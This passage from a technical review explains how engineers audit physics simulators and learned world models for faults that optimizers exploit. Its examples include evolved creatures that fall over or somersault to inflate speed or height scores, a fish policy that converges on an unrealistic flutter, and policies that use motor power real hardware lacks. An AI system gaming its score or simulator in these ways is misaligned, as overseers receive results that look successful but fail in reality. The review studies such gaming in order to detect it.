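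The row-by-row comparison detected more faults under noise, but it can't identify which law failed. The rank test identified the correct constraint for every fault it detected. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the residuals, it identified the correct constraint for 14 of the 15 faults, so most of the rank test's advantage comes from the residuals rather than the choice of statistical test.

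Measurement noise mainly harms the energy check. Without noise, the check caught a 0.01% error in Acrobot's second mass, the smallest error tried, but with noise the error had to reach 10% before the check caught it. A geometric constraint tests Reacher's link length, and it still caught a 0.1% error with noise. Positions estimated from video contain measurement noise, but a simulator's internal log does not.

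An engineer can easily make this test too sensitive, for example by cutting each trajectory into blocks and counting the blocks as independent runs. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran 500 comparisons between correct simulators with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The actual rate reached 10.2% in the worst setting when they used blocks, but never exceeded 1.4% when they used whole trajectories.

A rank test ignores the size of differences. It can give a highly significant result for residuals that differ only in the seventeenth digit, so it needs a cut-off such as 10⁻⁸. For the same reason, the p-value doesn't measure how bad a fault is. A 0.1% error in gravity and a 30% error in mass gave the same p-value, although the residual rose 12-million-fold for the first and 2-billion-fold for the second. An audit should therefore report the residual ratio as well as the p-value.

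Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael chose these faults by hand, and most of them act throughout the run. An optimizer may instead find a fault that acts for only a few milliseconds, as happened with the hopper, and a residual averaged over the whole trajectory would understate its effect.

### Violations that don't help the score

A large violation may have no effect on the score, or may even lower it. The residual's sign and its value in units of the score give a first indication of whether the violation raised the score. The hopper's extra eight centimetres matter if it is scored on jump height, but hardly matter if it is scored on standing still for the rest of the run.

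*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of robot benchmarks, shows how often a violation can work against a policy. In one simulated episode, a robot whose task was to put a 10-gram can in a basket placed it there and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while no part of the robot touched it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The can had gained 2.4 joules, about 250 times what it would gain by falling ten centimetres.

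Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and looks for an object that

- touched another body within the last 40 milliseconds,
- is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second,
- changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step, and
- then travels at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds, either flying free or in violent contact with its container.

SimuGuard discards the event if the object's speed is at most 1.5 times what its fall would explain, or if the robot was pushing another body that carried the object along. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object has more than 2.25 times the kinetic energy that gravity supplied. This test is a rough substitute for an energy balance because SimuGuard doesn't compute the work done on the object.

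On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, human reviewers confirmed far fewer of the flags, only 26% on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo. Many of RoboLab's false flags came from a shelf rack sliding on a table. The tool is therefore better at selecting clips for a person to check than at counting artifacts by itself.

Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions, on all 50 tasks of the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. SimuGuard flagged 80 of 2,060 episodes, 59 of them from five tasks in which the robot puts something into a thin-walled container. On those tasks, 40 of the model's 44 failures contained an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other tasks.

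LingBot-VA doesn't seem to have learned to trigger the fault. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact positions of the objects, produced an artifact in 18 of 60 runs (30%) on the can task, compared with 37 of 90 (41%) for LingBot-VA. The starting scenes differ, and a gap of this size could be due to chance.

The artifacts sometimes helped, since an ejected can may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed the flagged episodes from the five tasks while briefly limiting how fast the engine could push the object out. This turned 21 of the 40 failures into successes and 10 of the 19 successes into failures, raising the overall success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. They studied evaluation, not training, but a policy trained in this simulator might learn to keep objects away from container walls to avoid ejections that wouldn't happen in reality.

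On another benchmark, LIBERO, large violations made almost no difference to a policy's success rate. Its developers stored 2,000 starting scenes, and in 650 of them some objects begin inside the floor or table, up to 38 millimetres deep. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 metres per second, and they come to rest before the robot moves. The policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began this way and in 94.8% of the others.

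### Changing one thing and running it again

If repairing a fault removes the gain, the gain probably depended on the fault, but almost any change to a sensitive simulation can alter the outcome. Zhou and colleagues took 21 failed episodes involving a can and let LingBot-VA take over one second before the artifact. With the physics unchanged, it succeeded in 10 of them, because the policy samples its actions at random and a new sample often avoided the problem. With a cap on the object's speed, it succeeded in 15. Without the unchanged-physics runs for comparison, an engineer would have wrongly credited the cap with all 15 successes.

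They therefore replayed the recorded motor commands exactly, changed one setting 0.1 seconds before the artifact, and verified that everything before that point matched the recording bit for bit. Each replay had to start from the beginning because PhysX, the physics engine RoboTwin uses, can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch. The table gives the results for the can task.

| Change | Failures that became successes (of 21) | Median peak speed of the can (m/s) |
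|---|---|---|
| Separate overlapping bodies at no more than 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 |
| Make the can ten times heavier | 14 | 3.72 |
| Give the contact solver more iterations | 12 | 11.20 |

All three changes rescued more than half of the failures, but only the first kept the can slow, so the number of rescued runs alone is poor evidence about the cause. As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied a brief version of the speed limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcomes changed.

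A repair can also hurt task performance. Leaving the speed limit on for whole episodes cut LingBot-VA's success at placing objects in a basket from 18 of 20 to 10 of 20. Removing an exploit would also lower the score, so an engineer could mistake this drop for evidence of one. The best defence is to find and fix the underlying fault while changing as little else as possible.

In this case the cause was one constant in PhysX's collision detection. To measure the distance between two bodies, the engine uses triangles between points on their surfaces, and it rejects any triangle below a minimum area. In the version RoboTwin uses, that minimum is about 1.7 square centimetres, and the small pieces of a thin wall can produce smaller triangles. The engine then stops the calculation early and reports a deep overlap between bodies that don't touch. In the can episodes, the median reported overlap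 was 21.5 millimetres, although the pieces were typically 15 millimetres apart.

PhysX removes the whole overlap in one step. Covering 21.5 millimetres in a 4-millisecond step takes 5.4 metres per second. In a 1-millisecond step it would take 21.5 metres per second, with 16 times the energy. The usual rerun at a smaller step would therefore probably have made this artifact worse, since not every numerical fault shrinks with the step.

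A later version of PhysX uses a much smaller limit. When only that limit was changed, the collision code no longer reported any of the 20 false contacts Zhou and colleagues had traced, and it still reported the four real ones at the correct depth. The team then ran new episodes in the repaired engine. HyVLA, a second robot model, chooses actions from camera images and an instruction.

| Model and tasks | Episodes | Successes before repair | Successes after repair |
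|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 100 | 89 | 98 |
| HyVLA, five container tasks | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| HyVLA, the same tasks, further episodes | 200 | 179 | 196 |
| LingBot-VA, 39 other tasks | 780 | 721 | 719 |

In the 200-episode test, the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 30 to zero after the repair. If the policies had been exploiting the fault, their successes should have fallen too. Instead, successes rose on the container tasks and barely changed on the others, so the fault had been lowering the policies' scores.

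The repair also changed which model looked best. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on a real robot, with 30 trials each. HyVLA ranked first in the released simulator but fourth on the robot. The rank correlation between simulator and robot was 0.40 before the repair and 0.97 after it, though five models are too few for a precise estimate.

Fixing one fault doesn't remove every fault of the same kind. When a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX, the light cube shot away at 63 metres per second. The two cubes actually overlapped, by up to 32 millimetres, and changing the constant made no difference.

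Replaying a trajectory after a repair shows whether that trajectory depended on the fault. Even if it did, a legitimate motion might score just as well. To find out, the engineer has to run the search again in the repaired simulator.

### Tolerances in crash and movement simulation

Engineers in older fields, such as roadside safety, have had to decide how much residual to accept. Roadside-safety engineers simulate crashes to judge small changes to guardrails that have already passed a real crash test. In the National Academies' *Procedures for Verification and Validation of Computer Simulations Used for Roadside Safety* (2011), verification includes checking that the results conserve energy, momentum and mass, and validation means comparing them with a physical test. The analyst must report the total energy, the energy balance and several signs of numerical trouble, such as hourglass energy,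 which goes into spurious zigzag deformations of the mesh, and the simulation must meet the criterion for each.

The comparison with the crash test is more lenient. Results generally have to agree within 20%, so a simulated impact speed of 10.5 metres per second is acceptable when the test gave 9. The analyst may also excuse a mismatch, such as a flat tyre that the simulation didn't reproduce, by explaining why it is unimportant. The analyst may not excuse a failed conservation criterion this way. MwRSF, a roadside-safety laboratory in Nebraska, used the procedure to evaluate three guardrail simulations and judged two of them valid "with exceptions".

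In movement simulation, researchers record a person's motion with cameras and the force from the ground with a plate in the floor. Both measurements contain errors, and the masses of the body parts are estimates, so force doesn't exactly equal mass times acceleration. The software makes up the difference by adding an artificial force and moment at the pelvis, whose sizes are called residuals. *Effects of external hand force modeling on validity of inverse analysis* reports that Hicks and colleagues recommended keeping both the peak and the root-mean-square vertical residual force below 5% of the net external force.

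The developers of OpenSim, a widely used program for such simulations, also give limits in newtons. *Effectively Quantifying the Performance of Lower-Limb Exoskeletons* reports residual forces within these limits for eight walking subjects, with a root mean square of 7.1 newtons and a peak of 17.9. Some checks are much stricter. *Pre‐operative prediction of soft tissue balancing in knee arthoplasty part 1* reports that its knee model conserved momentum to within 0.1%.

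| Use | Quantity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Structural simulation in Abaqus | total energy | generally 1% |
| PhysCodeBench's checks on generated programs | momentum and energy in collisions | 5% |
| Human movement, Hicks and colleagues | vertical residual force | 5% of net external force |
| Human movement, OpenSim | residual force | 10 N root-mean-square, 25 N peak |
| Human movement, OpenSim | residual moment | 50 N·m root-mean-square, 75 N·m peak |
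| Knee model | momentum | 0.1% root-mean-square |

These limits aren't safe to copy into an audit of an optimizer. A steady forward residual force of just under 10 newtons meets both of OpenSim's force limits, yet in ten seconds it would bring a 70-kilogram body from rest to 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking speed, without any force from the ground. This matters little in movement simulation, because the person really did walk and nobody selected the recording for its residual. An optimizer rewarded for distance would select the trajectories on which the residual always points forward. The audit should therefore also limit the cumulative residual in each direction, with the limits set from matched ordinary runs in the same simulator.

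*Bridging the sim2real gap*, a review of movement simulation, repeats the advice to adjust inertia values or the recorded motion if residuals remain large. This is reasonable when the motion happened and the body's masses are uncertain. In an audit, the same adjustment could make an impossible motion pass, so the auditor has to set the masses before looking at the residual and leave them unchanged afterward.

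## Exploits that leave every conservation law intact

A trajectory can satisfy every balance exactly and still be one the real system would never follow. This can happen because the balances are too few to determine the motion, or because they are computed from the logged forces and so hold even when no real motor could supply those forces. Sometimes the trajectory is physically right and the error is only in the score.

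### Ten equations for 36 numbers

When a four-legged robot with twelve joints is in mid-air, 18 numbers describe its position, orientation and joint angles, and 18 more describe how fast these change. Energy balance gives one equation for these 36 numbers, momentum and angular momentum give three each, and the path of the centre of mass, which momentum determines, gives another three. The states that satisfy all ten equations form a 26-dimensional set, and a simulator can put the robot anywhere in that set without leaving a residual. For example, it could swing two legs too fast and the other two too slowly, as long as the totals stay correct.

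In general, if n numbers describe the state and the balances fix k independent quantities, errors in n − k directions leave no residual. One of these directions runs along the true path, so an error in it only makes the robot early or late. Errors in the other directions put the robot in states the real run never reaches.

This argument assumes that the conservation laws leave many directions free, which depends on the system. A frictionless pendulum's state has two variables, angle and angular velocity, and one conserved quantity, energy. The only free direction runs along the path, so a trajectory with the right energy can be wrong only in its timing.

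Acrobot, a double pendulum, is a more complex case. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael count its independent constraints by computing the rank of the matrix of constraint gradients. Acrobot's six observed numbers satisfy two angle identities and, with the motor off, conservation of energy. The rank is three, which leaves three dimensions, the same number as the set of all possible motions at that energy. The paper concludes that a zero residual is locally sufficient, and that without the energy constraint it would only be necessary. But a zero residual shows only that the state belongs to some run with that energy. A single run is a curve, so a wrong state can still depart from it in two independent directions while the residual stays at zero.

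The argument also assumes that simulators err in the free directions, and astronomers have good evidence that they do. *Treecode2* (2026) notes that no reference solutions exist for more than two bodies moving under gravity, so researchers generally prefer simulations that conserve energy and momentum closely. *PeTar* (2020), which describes a program for simulating star clusters, warns that this preference can mislead. If a simulation treats every pair of stars orbiting each other as isolated from the rest of the cluster, it avoids the hardest calculations and conserves energy much better, but the results are "completely wrong". Weakening gravity at short distances has a similar effect.

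Even without such shortcuts, errors can change a trajectory while leaving its conserved quantities intact. According to *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations* (2014), once a computed three-body solution has diverged from the true one, it wanders randomly through states that are physically allowed or close to it. Portegies Zwart and Boekholt found in *On the minimal accuracy required for simulating self-gravitating systems* (2014) that such solutions are individually unreliable but have the right statistics in large collections. They conjecture that this holds as long as each run conserves energy to within 10%. This is enough for an astronomer who studies averages, but an optimizer returns one trajectory, selected for its score, so errors that would cancel in an average can determine which trajectory it returns.

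An error matters only if it affects the score. A jumper's centre of mass can't rise higher than its energy allows, so a closed energy balance protects a height score, provided the work in the balance is realistic. It doesn't protect a distance score, because a body can coast at constant energy for as long as the run lasts.

An engineer can remove the free directions by testing the full equation of motion, which supplies one equation per joint and six for the body. Together with the rule that velocity is the rate of change of position, these equations determine the next state up to integration error. But they take the logged forces as inputs, and most of the exploits below get their advantage from those forces.

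### Right energy, wrong time or direction

A common integrator, the implicit midpoint rule, shows how a timing error can escape every balance. For a mass on a spring with natural frequency ω and time step h, it computes the new position x′ and velocity v′ from

x′ = x + h(v + v′)/2

v′ = v − hω²(x + x′)/2

Multiplying the first equation by ω²(x + x′) and the second by v + v′, then adding, gives v′² + ω²x′² = v² + ω²x², so the energy is exactly constant. The position changes by exactly the average velocity times the step, and the momentum by exactly the average force times the step, so those tests pass too.

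On a graph of v against ωx, the midpoint rule turns the motion through 2 arctan(hω/2) in each step, which is less than the true angle hω. With a frequency of 10 radians per second and a step of 0.05 seconds, the simulated mass oscillates 2% too slowly and is about a third of a cycle behind after ten seconds. A planner that times a catch with this simulator would miss. Rerunning with a step one-tenth as long would cut the error about a hundredfold, so comparing the two runs would reveal a timing error that the energy balance doesn't show.

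Tupper, in *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators*, proves that this is the only kind of error possible in a similar but broader case. The system has one position and one momentum, and the integrator conserves both energy and area (any patch of states on the graph keeps its area as it moves). Such an integrator follows the exact path at a constant multiple of the right speed. Tupper also shows that no practical integrator can conserve both for every system of this kind, so an engine built to conserve energy exactly will usually get something else wrong. For example, the integrator in *Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) preserves energy but not the geometric structure that, in one dimension, amounts to preserving area.

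Timing errors also come from hardware that the simulator idealizes. A real motor may respond 14 milliseconds after a command, while the simulated one responds at once. A joint turning at 10 radians per second moves 8 degrees in that time. The energy balance still closes because it multiplies torque by speed at the moment the torque acts.

An error in the direction of motion can also leave the energy balance intact, because a force at right angles to the motion does no work. Suppose a simulated car takes a bend with a 50-metre radius at a steady 30 metres per second. Its sideways acceleration is v²/r = 18 metres per second squared, or 1.8 times gravity, far more than an ordinary road tyre can supply. The energy balance closes, and the change in momentum matches the logged tyre force. The trajectory fails only the friction check, and only if the engineer uses the real coefficient of friction.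 With a coefficient of 1, the car would slide off the bend above 22 metres per second.

### Whose length and whose mass

A frictionless pendulum shows what separates a self-check from a reference check. With mass m on a light rod of length L, its energy is

E = ½mL²θ̇² + mgL(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle from the vertical and θ̇ its rate of change. Let the simulator use a length Lₛ while the real rod has length Lᵣ. The self-check puts Lₛ into the formula, and the energy is constant. For a pendulum released from rest at angle θ₀, this means that the simulated motion satisfies ½Lₛθ̇² = g(cos θ − cos θ₀). Putting this motion into the formula with the real length gives

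E_ref = mgLᵣ[(1 − cos θ) + (Lᵣ/Lₛ)(cos θ − cos θ₀)]

At release, the second term is zero. At the bottom of the swing, E_ref is Lᵣ/Lₛ times its value at release. If the simulated rod is 1 metre long and the real one is 1.1 metres, E_ref rises by 10% on every downswing and falls back on every upswing. For a 1-kilogram weight released from 60 degrees, it varies between 5.40 and 5.94 joules, even though the self-check detects no violation. If the log includes the weight's position, the engineer can spot the mismatch without calculating the energy, because the weight is 1 metre from the pivot instead of 1.1.

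A wrong mass, by contrast, passes the check. Mass multiplies every term of E, so replacing the simulated mass mₛ with the real mass mᵣ multiplies the energy by mᵣ/mₛ at every instant, and the reference energy is as constant as before. The error is harmless here because a free pendulum swings the same way whatever its mass.

Once a motor drives the pendulum, mass matters, and the reference check can detect it. The motor's work W equals the rise in the simulated energy, so the reference residual is

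R = (mᵣ/mₛ − 1)W

If a simulator uses a mass of 2 kilograms and the real mass is 3, an energy check that applies the real mass to the simulated motion leaves a residual of 5 joules after a motor does 10 joules of work. Similarly, if every mass and inertia in a robot is wrong by the same factor, the error won't show up in a run with the motors off. The reference check should therefore use trajectories in which the motors do substantial work.

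An engineer also can't count on training to reveal a wrong mass. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained policies to swing Acrobot up, with extra reward for approaching a target energy, which they calculated using formulas from simulators with a wrong mass. On a measure of learning speed, where higher is better, the correct formula scored −91.3, and formulas with mass errors of 10%, 30% and 100% scored −90.8, −88.6 and −90.8. Without the extra reward, the score was −147.8. As Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael point out, the policy adapts to such an error without revealing it, and problems appear when the policy moves to hardware with the right mass.

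A reference check also can't test a parameter that had no effect on the run. If no foot slipped or came close to slipping, the trajectory contains no evidence about the floor's friction.

### A consistent world with something missing

In a simulator without air, a ball launched at 40 metres per second and 45 degrees lands 163 metres away, and its energy stays constant. At that speed, air drag on a real baseball is about equal to its weight and would initially remove about 56 joules per second from its 116 joules of kinetic energy. A reference check with the correct mass and gravity still passes the airless flight unless the engineer also includes drag.

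Missing physics is most useful to an optimizer when it makes two different motions look equally good. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a policy to control a soft robotic fish with one motor, which bends the tail through a pair of tendons. Like the water around Karl Sims's creatures, their simulated water has no wake. The force on the fish depends only on how fast each part is moving at that instant. For a tail that beats with amplitude A and frequency f,

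v = 2πfA and thrust ∝ v²

A 40-millimetre stroke once per second therefore produces the same thrust as a 5-millimetre flutter eight times per second. Real fish swim by shedding vortices with large, slow strokes. When the policy could command the motor angle directly, it converged on the flutter.

A self-check would not flag the flutter, because the tail moves exactly as it should under the simulated motor and water forces. A reference check would need a more accurate law for the water force, which a simple term can't capture because the real force depends on how the water has been moving.

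Maloney and colleagues explain why the obvious restrictions fail. If the tail has a maximum speed, the policy reaches the same speed with a smaller amplitude and a higher frequency. A filter that smooths the motor command also reduces the amplitude, and the policy then raises the frequency further. They succeeded by letting the policy choose only the shape, size and frequency of a rhythmic stroke, with a hard ceiling on the frequency. In an outdoor pool, the fish then came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 targets when nothing disturbed it, beating its tail at about 1.3 strokes per second.

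They also found that they could separate the two gaits by computing how much of the tail's motion, measured by its squared velocity, fell below 4 hertz. They chose that cutoff because they had fitted the water model to recordings of the real fish at tail frequencies of 1 to 4 hertz.

| Motion | Share below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Recordings used to fit the water model | 92% |
| Policy with a frequency ceiling, in simulation | 97% |
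| Policy with direct control, in simulation | 44% |
| Policy with direct control and a filter, swimming forward | 93% |
| Policy with direct control and a filter, gait reversed | 68% |

This test checks whether the optimizer has left the region where anyone has compared the simulator with reality. It can't determine whether the flutter would fail. Maloney and colleagues never ran the direct-control policy on the real fish, and they trained the three policies against different water and motor models, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

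### Motors that are too strong

The energy balance treats any amount of motor work as legitimate. A real electric motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply as it spins, so the torque it can produce falls as its speed rises. In the simplest model, torque falls linearly from τ₀ at standstill to zero at a top speed ω₀, so the motor's maximum power is τ₀ω₀/4, reached at half the top speed. A simulator that limits torque to τ₀ and speed to ω₀ separately allows power up to τ₀ω₀, four times as much.

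*Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained without a realistic torque–speed limit exploit combinations of torque and speed that the real motors can't deliver. On BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot, the hardware then cuts the torque, and the robot loses power and pitches back and forth near its top speed.

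Their motor model also counts both components of the voltage that a loaded, spinning motor needs. These components are perpendicular, and the sum of their squares can't exceed the square of the maximum supply voltage. Simpler models count only the component that drives the torque, so they allow too much torque at high speed, when the other component uses up part of the available voltage.

Tao and colleagues trained the policies in Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo with realistic limits. The policy trained with the full motor model reached 12.4 metres per second. The one trained with the simpler voltage model reached 11.7, and the one trained with fixed limits on torque and speed reached 11.0. Outdoors, the BlackPanther2 robot ran at 11.65 metres per second.

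| Robot or method | Top speed in simulation (m/s) | Top speed outdoors (m/s) | Outdoor speed as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLvRL | 5.7 | 3.9 | 68% |
| HACL | 6.7 | 4.1 | 61% |
| Hound | 6.5 | 5.9 | 91% |
| BlackPanther2 | 12.4 | 11.65 | 94% |

Hound and BlackPanther2 have the two smallest gaps, and both were trained with torque–speed limits. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the robots and test conditions also differ. BlackPanther2 ran faster on a treadmill, at 13.2 metres per second, where it faced no headwind.

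Simulators also often omit limits on energy supply. Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, note that most work on evolving robots ignores energy use, and add a battery model to their simulator. Without a battery model, a gait that would drain a real battery in a minute passes every conservation check.

### Losses that are too large

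Unrealistic damping can help an optimizer by slowing motion without any motor effort. Suppose a winch lowers a load with its motor off. The weight exerts a torque of 20 newton-metres on the drum, and the simulated damping is 5 newton-metres per radian per second, so the drum settles at 4 radians per second. At this speed, the load loses 80 joules of potential energy in one second, the log records 80 joules of heat, and the residual is −80 + 80 = 0.

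If the real damping is 0.5, a drum at that speed would convert only 8 joules per second to heat. The reference residual is then −80 + 8 = −72 joules, and the real load would speed up until the drum turned at 40 radians per second.

This check requires an independent value for the damping. If the engineer doesn't have one and applies only the one-sided law that friction can't add energy, the winch passes because it loses energy.

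### Correct physics, wrong score

When Karl Sims first evolved creatures to move on land, he scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snakelike motion. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel farther.

A design scored on average speed can exploit the score by falling over, without violating any conservation law. If a uniform tower of height H tips over without its foot slipping, its centre of mass ends up H/2 to the side. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of H/20, so a tower ten metres tall scores half a metre per second, and doubling the height doubles the score. Gravity supplies the energy and the ground turns it into heat, so every conserved quantity is accounted for. A real tower would fall the same way, so improving the simulator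 wouldn't help.

Sims let each body collapse before measuring its speed, so that falling would not raise its score. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking. In a later experiment, where pairs of creatures competed for a cube, he also made taller creatures start farther away, but some still reached the cube by falling towards it.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble with jumping. He first scored creatures on the greatest height of their centre of mass. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, with a heavy head on a long, thin pole, and scored nearly ten times as high. They kicked the foot of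 the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

The falling head supplies more than enough energy to lift the foot. A 5-kilogram head releases 49 joules when it falls one metre, and lifting a 0.1-kilogram foot by one metre takes only about 1 joule. Sims used the height of whichever part is lowest at that moment as the score, which is harder to cheat in this way. A tower that stands still scores zero, and so does a pole with its head on the ground, however high its foot is.

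The residual cannot detect these loopholes, but the individual terms in the energy balance can still help. In a falling tower, the muscles do no work and all the kinetic energy comes from the starting height. An engineer who wants active walking could require that most of the energy come from the muscles. This would be a rule about the task, not a law of physics, and it would reject a legitimate design that walks down a slope on gravity alone.

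### What widens the check, and what still gets through

Adding the missing force to the balance catches an exploit only after someone has thought of that force. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search and a well-tested model of interatomic forces to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule that out, and the next results violated another physical law.

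Limits on force and power don't require a complete model of the motor, but a simple limit can be too loose. Take a motor with a standstill torque of 100 newton-metres, a top speed of 20 radians per second and the straight-line limit described above. Its greatest power is 500 watts. At 4 radians per second it can deliver 80 newton-metres. A simulated torque of 100 newton-metres at that speed exceeds the real limit but passes a power test, because the power is only 400 watts. *Booster Lab* (2026) takes a safer approach with a humanoid robot. It measures each motor's torque–speed curve and sets separate torque and speed limits at the point where the torque starts to drop. For the robot's knee joint these limits are 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second. The motor can deliver any combination within both limits, but the simulator also forbids some combinations that the real motor could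 deliver, such as a low torque at high speed.

Separate parameters help a reference check only if they are independent of the model being checked. When Maloney and colleagues fitted their water model, which left out vortices, the fit inflated the fin's drag and lift coefficients to compensate. In an early version, certain combinations of mass distribution and water coefficients made the simulated fish swim backward with a stroke that should have driven it forward. Taking the masses and inertias from the design drawings fixed the problem. A reference check that used the fitted coefficients would have contained the same error as the model.

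Randomly varying the parameters during training doesn't supply missing physics either. Multiplying the fish's thrust by 1.2 raises it equally for the slow stroke and the flutter, so the variation doesn't favor either one. *KlaskTron* (2026), which presents a robot platform for training competing policies, reports that policies trained with random variation around an idealized motor failed on the hardware. Policies trained with a motor model learned from 12.5 minutes of real motion worked without random variation.

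A second engine can test for a missing effect even if no one has added that effect to the balance, provided the second engine models it. Engineers can build one by altering the first. For a humanoid robot, *Contact-UAN* (2026) describes three altered simulators with more damping and friction, small errors in the joint sensors, heavier rotors and a motor delay of one to three steps. A policy that scores well only without the delay would fail in these simulators. But the alterations cover only the errors their designers chose, and two engines that both omit the wake would give matching results for the flutter.

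The second engine also needs its own test. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) required in advance that a published walking policy also walk in the study's separate physics model. The policy did walk there, although that model is neither the source of the training data nor the real robot.

The table shows the results for each class of exploit, assuming the simulator's code has no other faults. The reference check includes real limits on force as well as the conservation balances.

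| Exploit | Self-check | Reference check | State constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing air drag or wake | passes | fails only if it includes the missing force | passes |
| Motors too strong | passes | fails if it includes the real torque–speed limit | passes |
| Wrong length | passes | fails | fails if the log contains positions |
| All masses wrong by one factor, motors off | passes | passes | passes |
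| All masses wrong by one factor, motors on | passes | fails | passes |
| Integrator runs slow at constant energy | passes | passes | passes |
| Missing motor delay | passes | passes unless it includes the delay | passes |
| Tyres or feet grip too well | passes | fails if it includes the real friction limit | passes |
| Too much damping | passes | fails if the real damping is known | passes |
| Loophole in the score | passes | passes | passes |

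## Checking learned simulators and generated video

A conservation check on a physics engine starts from a log of forces, but a learned simulator has no such log because the network predicts the next state without computing forces. The state may be a list of physical quantities, a hidden vector with unlabeled entries, or a video frame. Training also does little to enforce energy conservation, because a tiny error at each step barely increases the training loss, even if the errors always have the same sign and add up over a rollout.

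*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026), a survey of world models, warns that these models can drift into states that are consistent with each other but physically impossible. It also argues that realistic video is poor evidence that a model's dynamics are correct.

The available checks depend on what the network outputs. If it predicts several physical quantities, an engineer can check whether they are consistent with each other. If it has a hidden state, the engineer can search that state for a quantity that stays constant. If it produces motion, the engineer can estimate the mass and friction that the motion implies and compare them with the real object's.

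### Joint angles and joint speeds

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh tested a published learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. One network takes the last 32 states and motor commands and predicts the next state, 50 times per simulated second. Each state has 45 numbers: the trunk's velocity and rotation rate, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, and the angle, speed and torque of every joint. A second network predicts which feet touch the ground and whether the episode has ended, for example because the robot fell.

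These outputs are enough to check that the robot's mechanical energy doesn't rise by more than the work its motors do. Torque times joint speed gives the motor power, the manufacturer's description gives the masses, and the vertical velocity gives the change in height. A full energy balance would also require contact forces and heat, which the network doesn't predict.

Singh tested a simpler relation that doesn't require masses. The kinematic residual measures how much the change in each predicted joint angle differs from the change implied by the predicted joint speeds. Singh divides this residual by the same residual in the recorded data, so a value of 1 means the rollout is as consistent as the recording. The released simulator scored 3.3, and a copy with half of its weights set to zero scored 363.

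To test whether the residual identifies inaccurate simulators, Singh trained many versions of the network, made compressed copies and built versions with other architectures. The table shows how well three checks ranked these simulators by prediction error after 100 steps. A rank correlation of 1 means the check put the simulators in exactly the right order.

| Check | 97 recurrent networks | 255 recurrent networks | 13 multilayer perceptrons | 12 state-space models | 13 Transformers |
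|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error one step ahead | 0.32 | 0.78 | −0.69 | 0.88 | −0.61 |
| Error eight steps ahead | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Kinematic residual | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The residual did at least as well as the eight-step error in every group, but its lead is uncertain. Among the 97 networks, the lead was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the comparison on the other architectures was inconclusive. The residual also needs no recording of what happened next, so an engineer can compute it on any rollout, including one that an optimizer chose. But when the motor commands came from a policy instead of the recording, the correlation for the 97 networks fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

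This kind of check failed as an alarm during a rollout. Singh tested whether a score built from kinematic checks could identify the steps at which the simulator had become worse than a forecast of no change. The score ranked a bad step above a good one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Singh also used the score to decide when to reset the simulator to the true state. The error after 368 steps was 10% higher than with the same number of resets on a fixed schedule.

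A bad step can still pass. Suppose every predicted knee angle is 5 degrees too large, but the predicted speeds are correct. The constant error cancels when one angle is subtracted from the next, so the change in angle is correct and the residual is zero at every step.

When Singh tried to repair a rollout by forcing the angles to follow from the speeds, the error after 368 steps grew by a factor of 2.3. The relation is only approximate at 50 steps per second. A joint that accelerates at 100 radians per second squared turns 0.02 radians (more than a degree) further in one step than its starting speed implies, and the correction treats this real motion as an error. The gravity direction has a length of exactly one by definition, and rescaling the prediction to that length reduced the error by 3.5%.

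### When a low residual is a bad sign

A rollout can also fit together because the simulated body just coasts. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, measure how far each predicted state departs from a simple forecast, such as motion at constant velocity:

residual = average of |x_{t+1} − forecast(x_t)|²

Real motion has a positive residual here because gravity and contacts change velocities, so a rollout with a residual of zero contains no forces.

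They applied this to DreamerV3, a widely used world model, trained on a simulated two-legged walker. They compared the height and vertical speed of the walker's body in imagined rollouts with those in the physics simulator. The residual in the imagined rollouts was about 180 times the simulator's over 16 steps and about 30 times over 64 steps.

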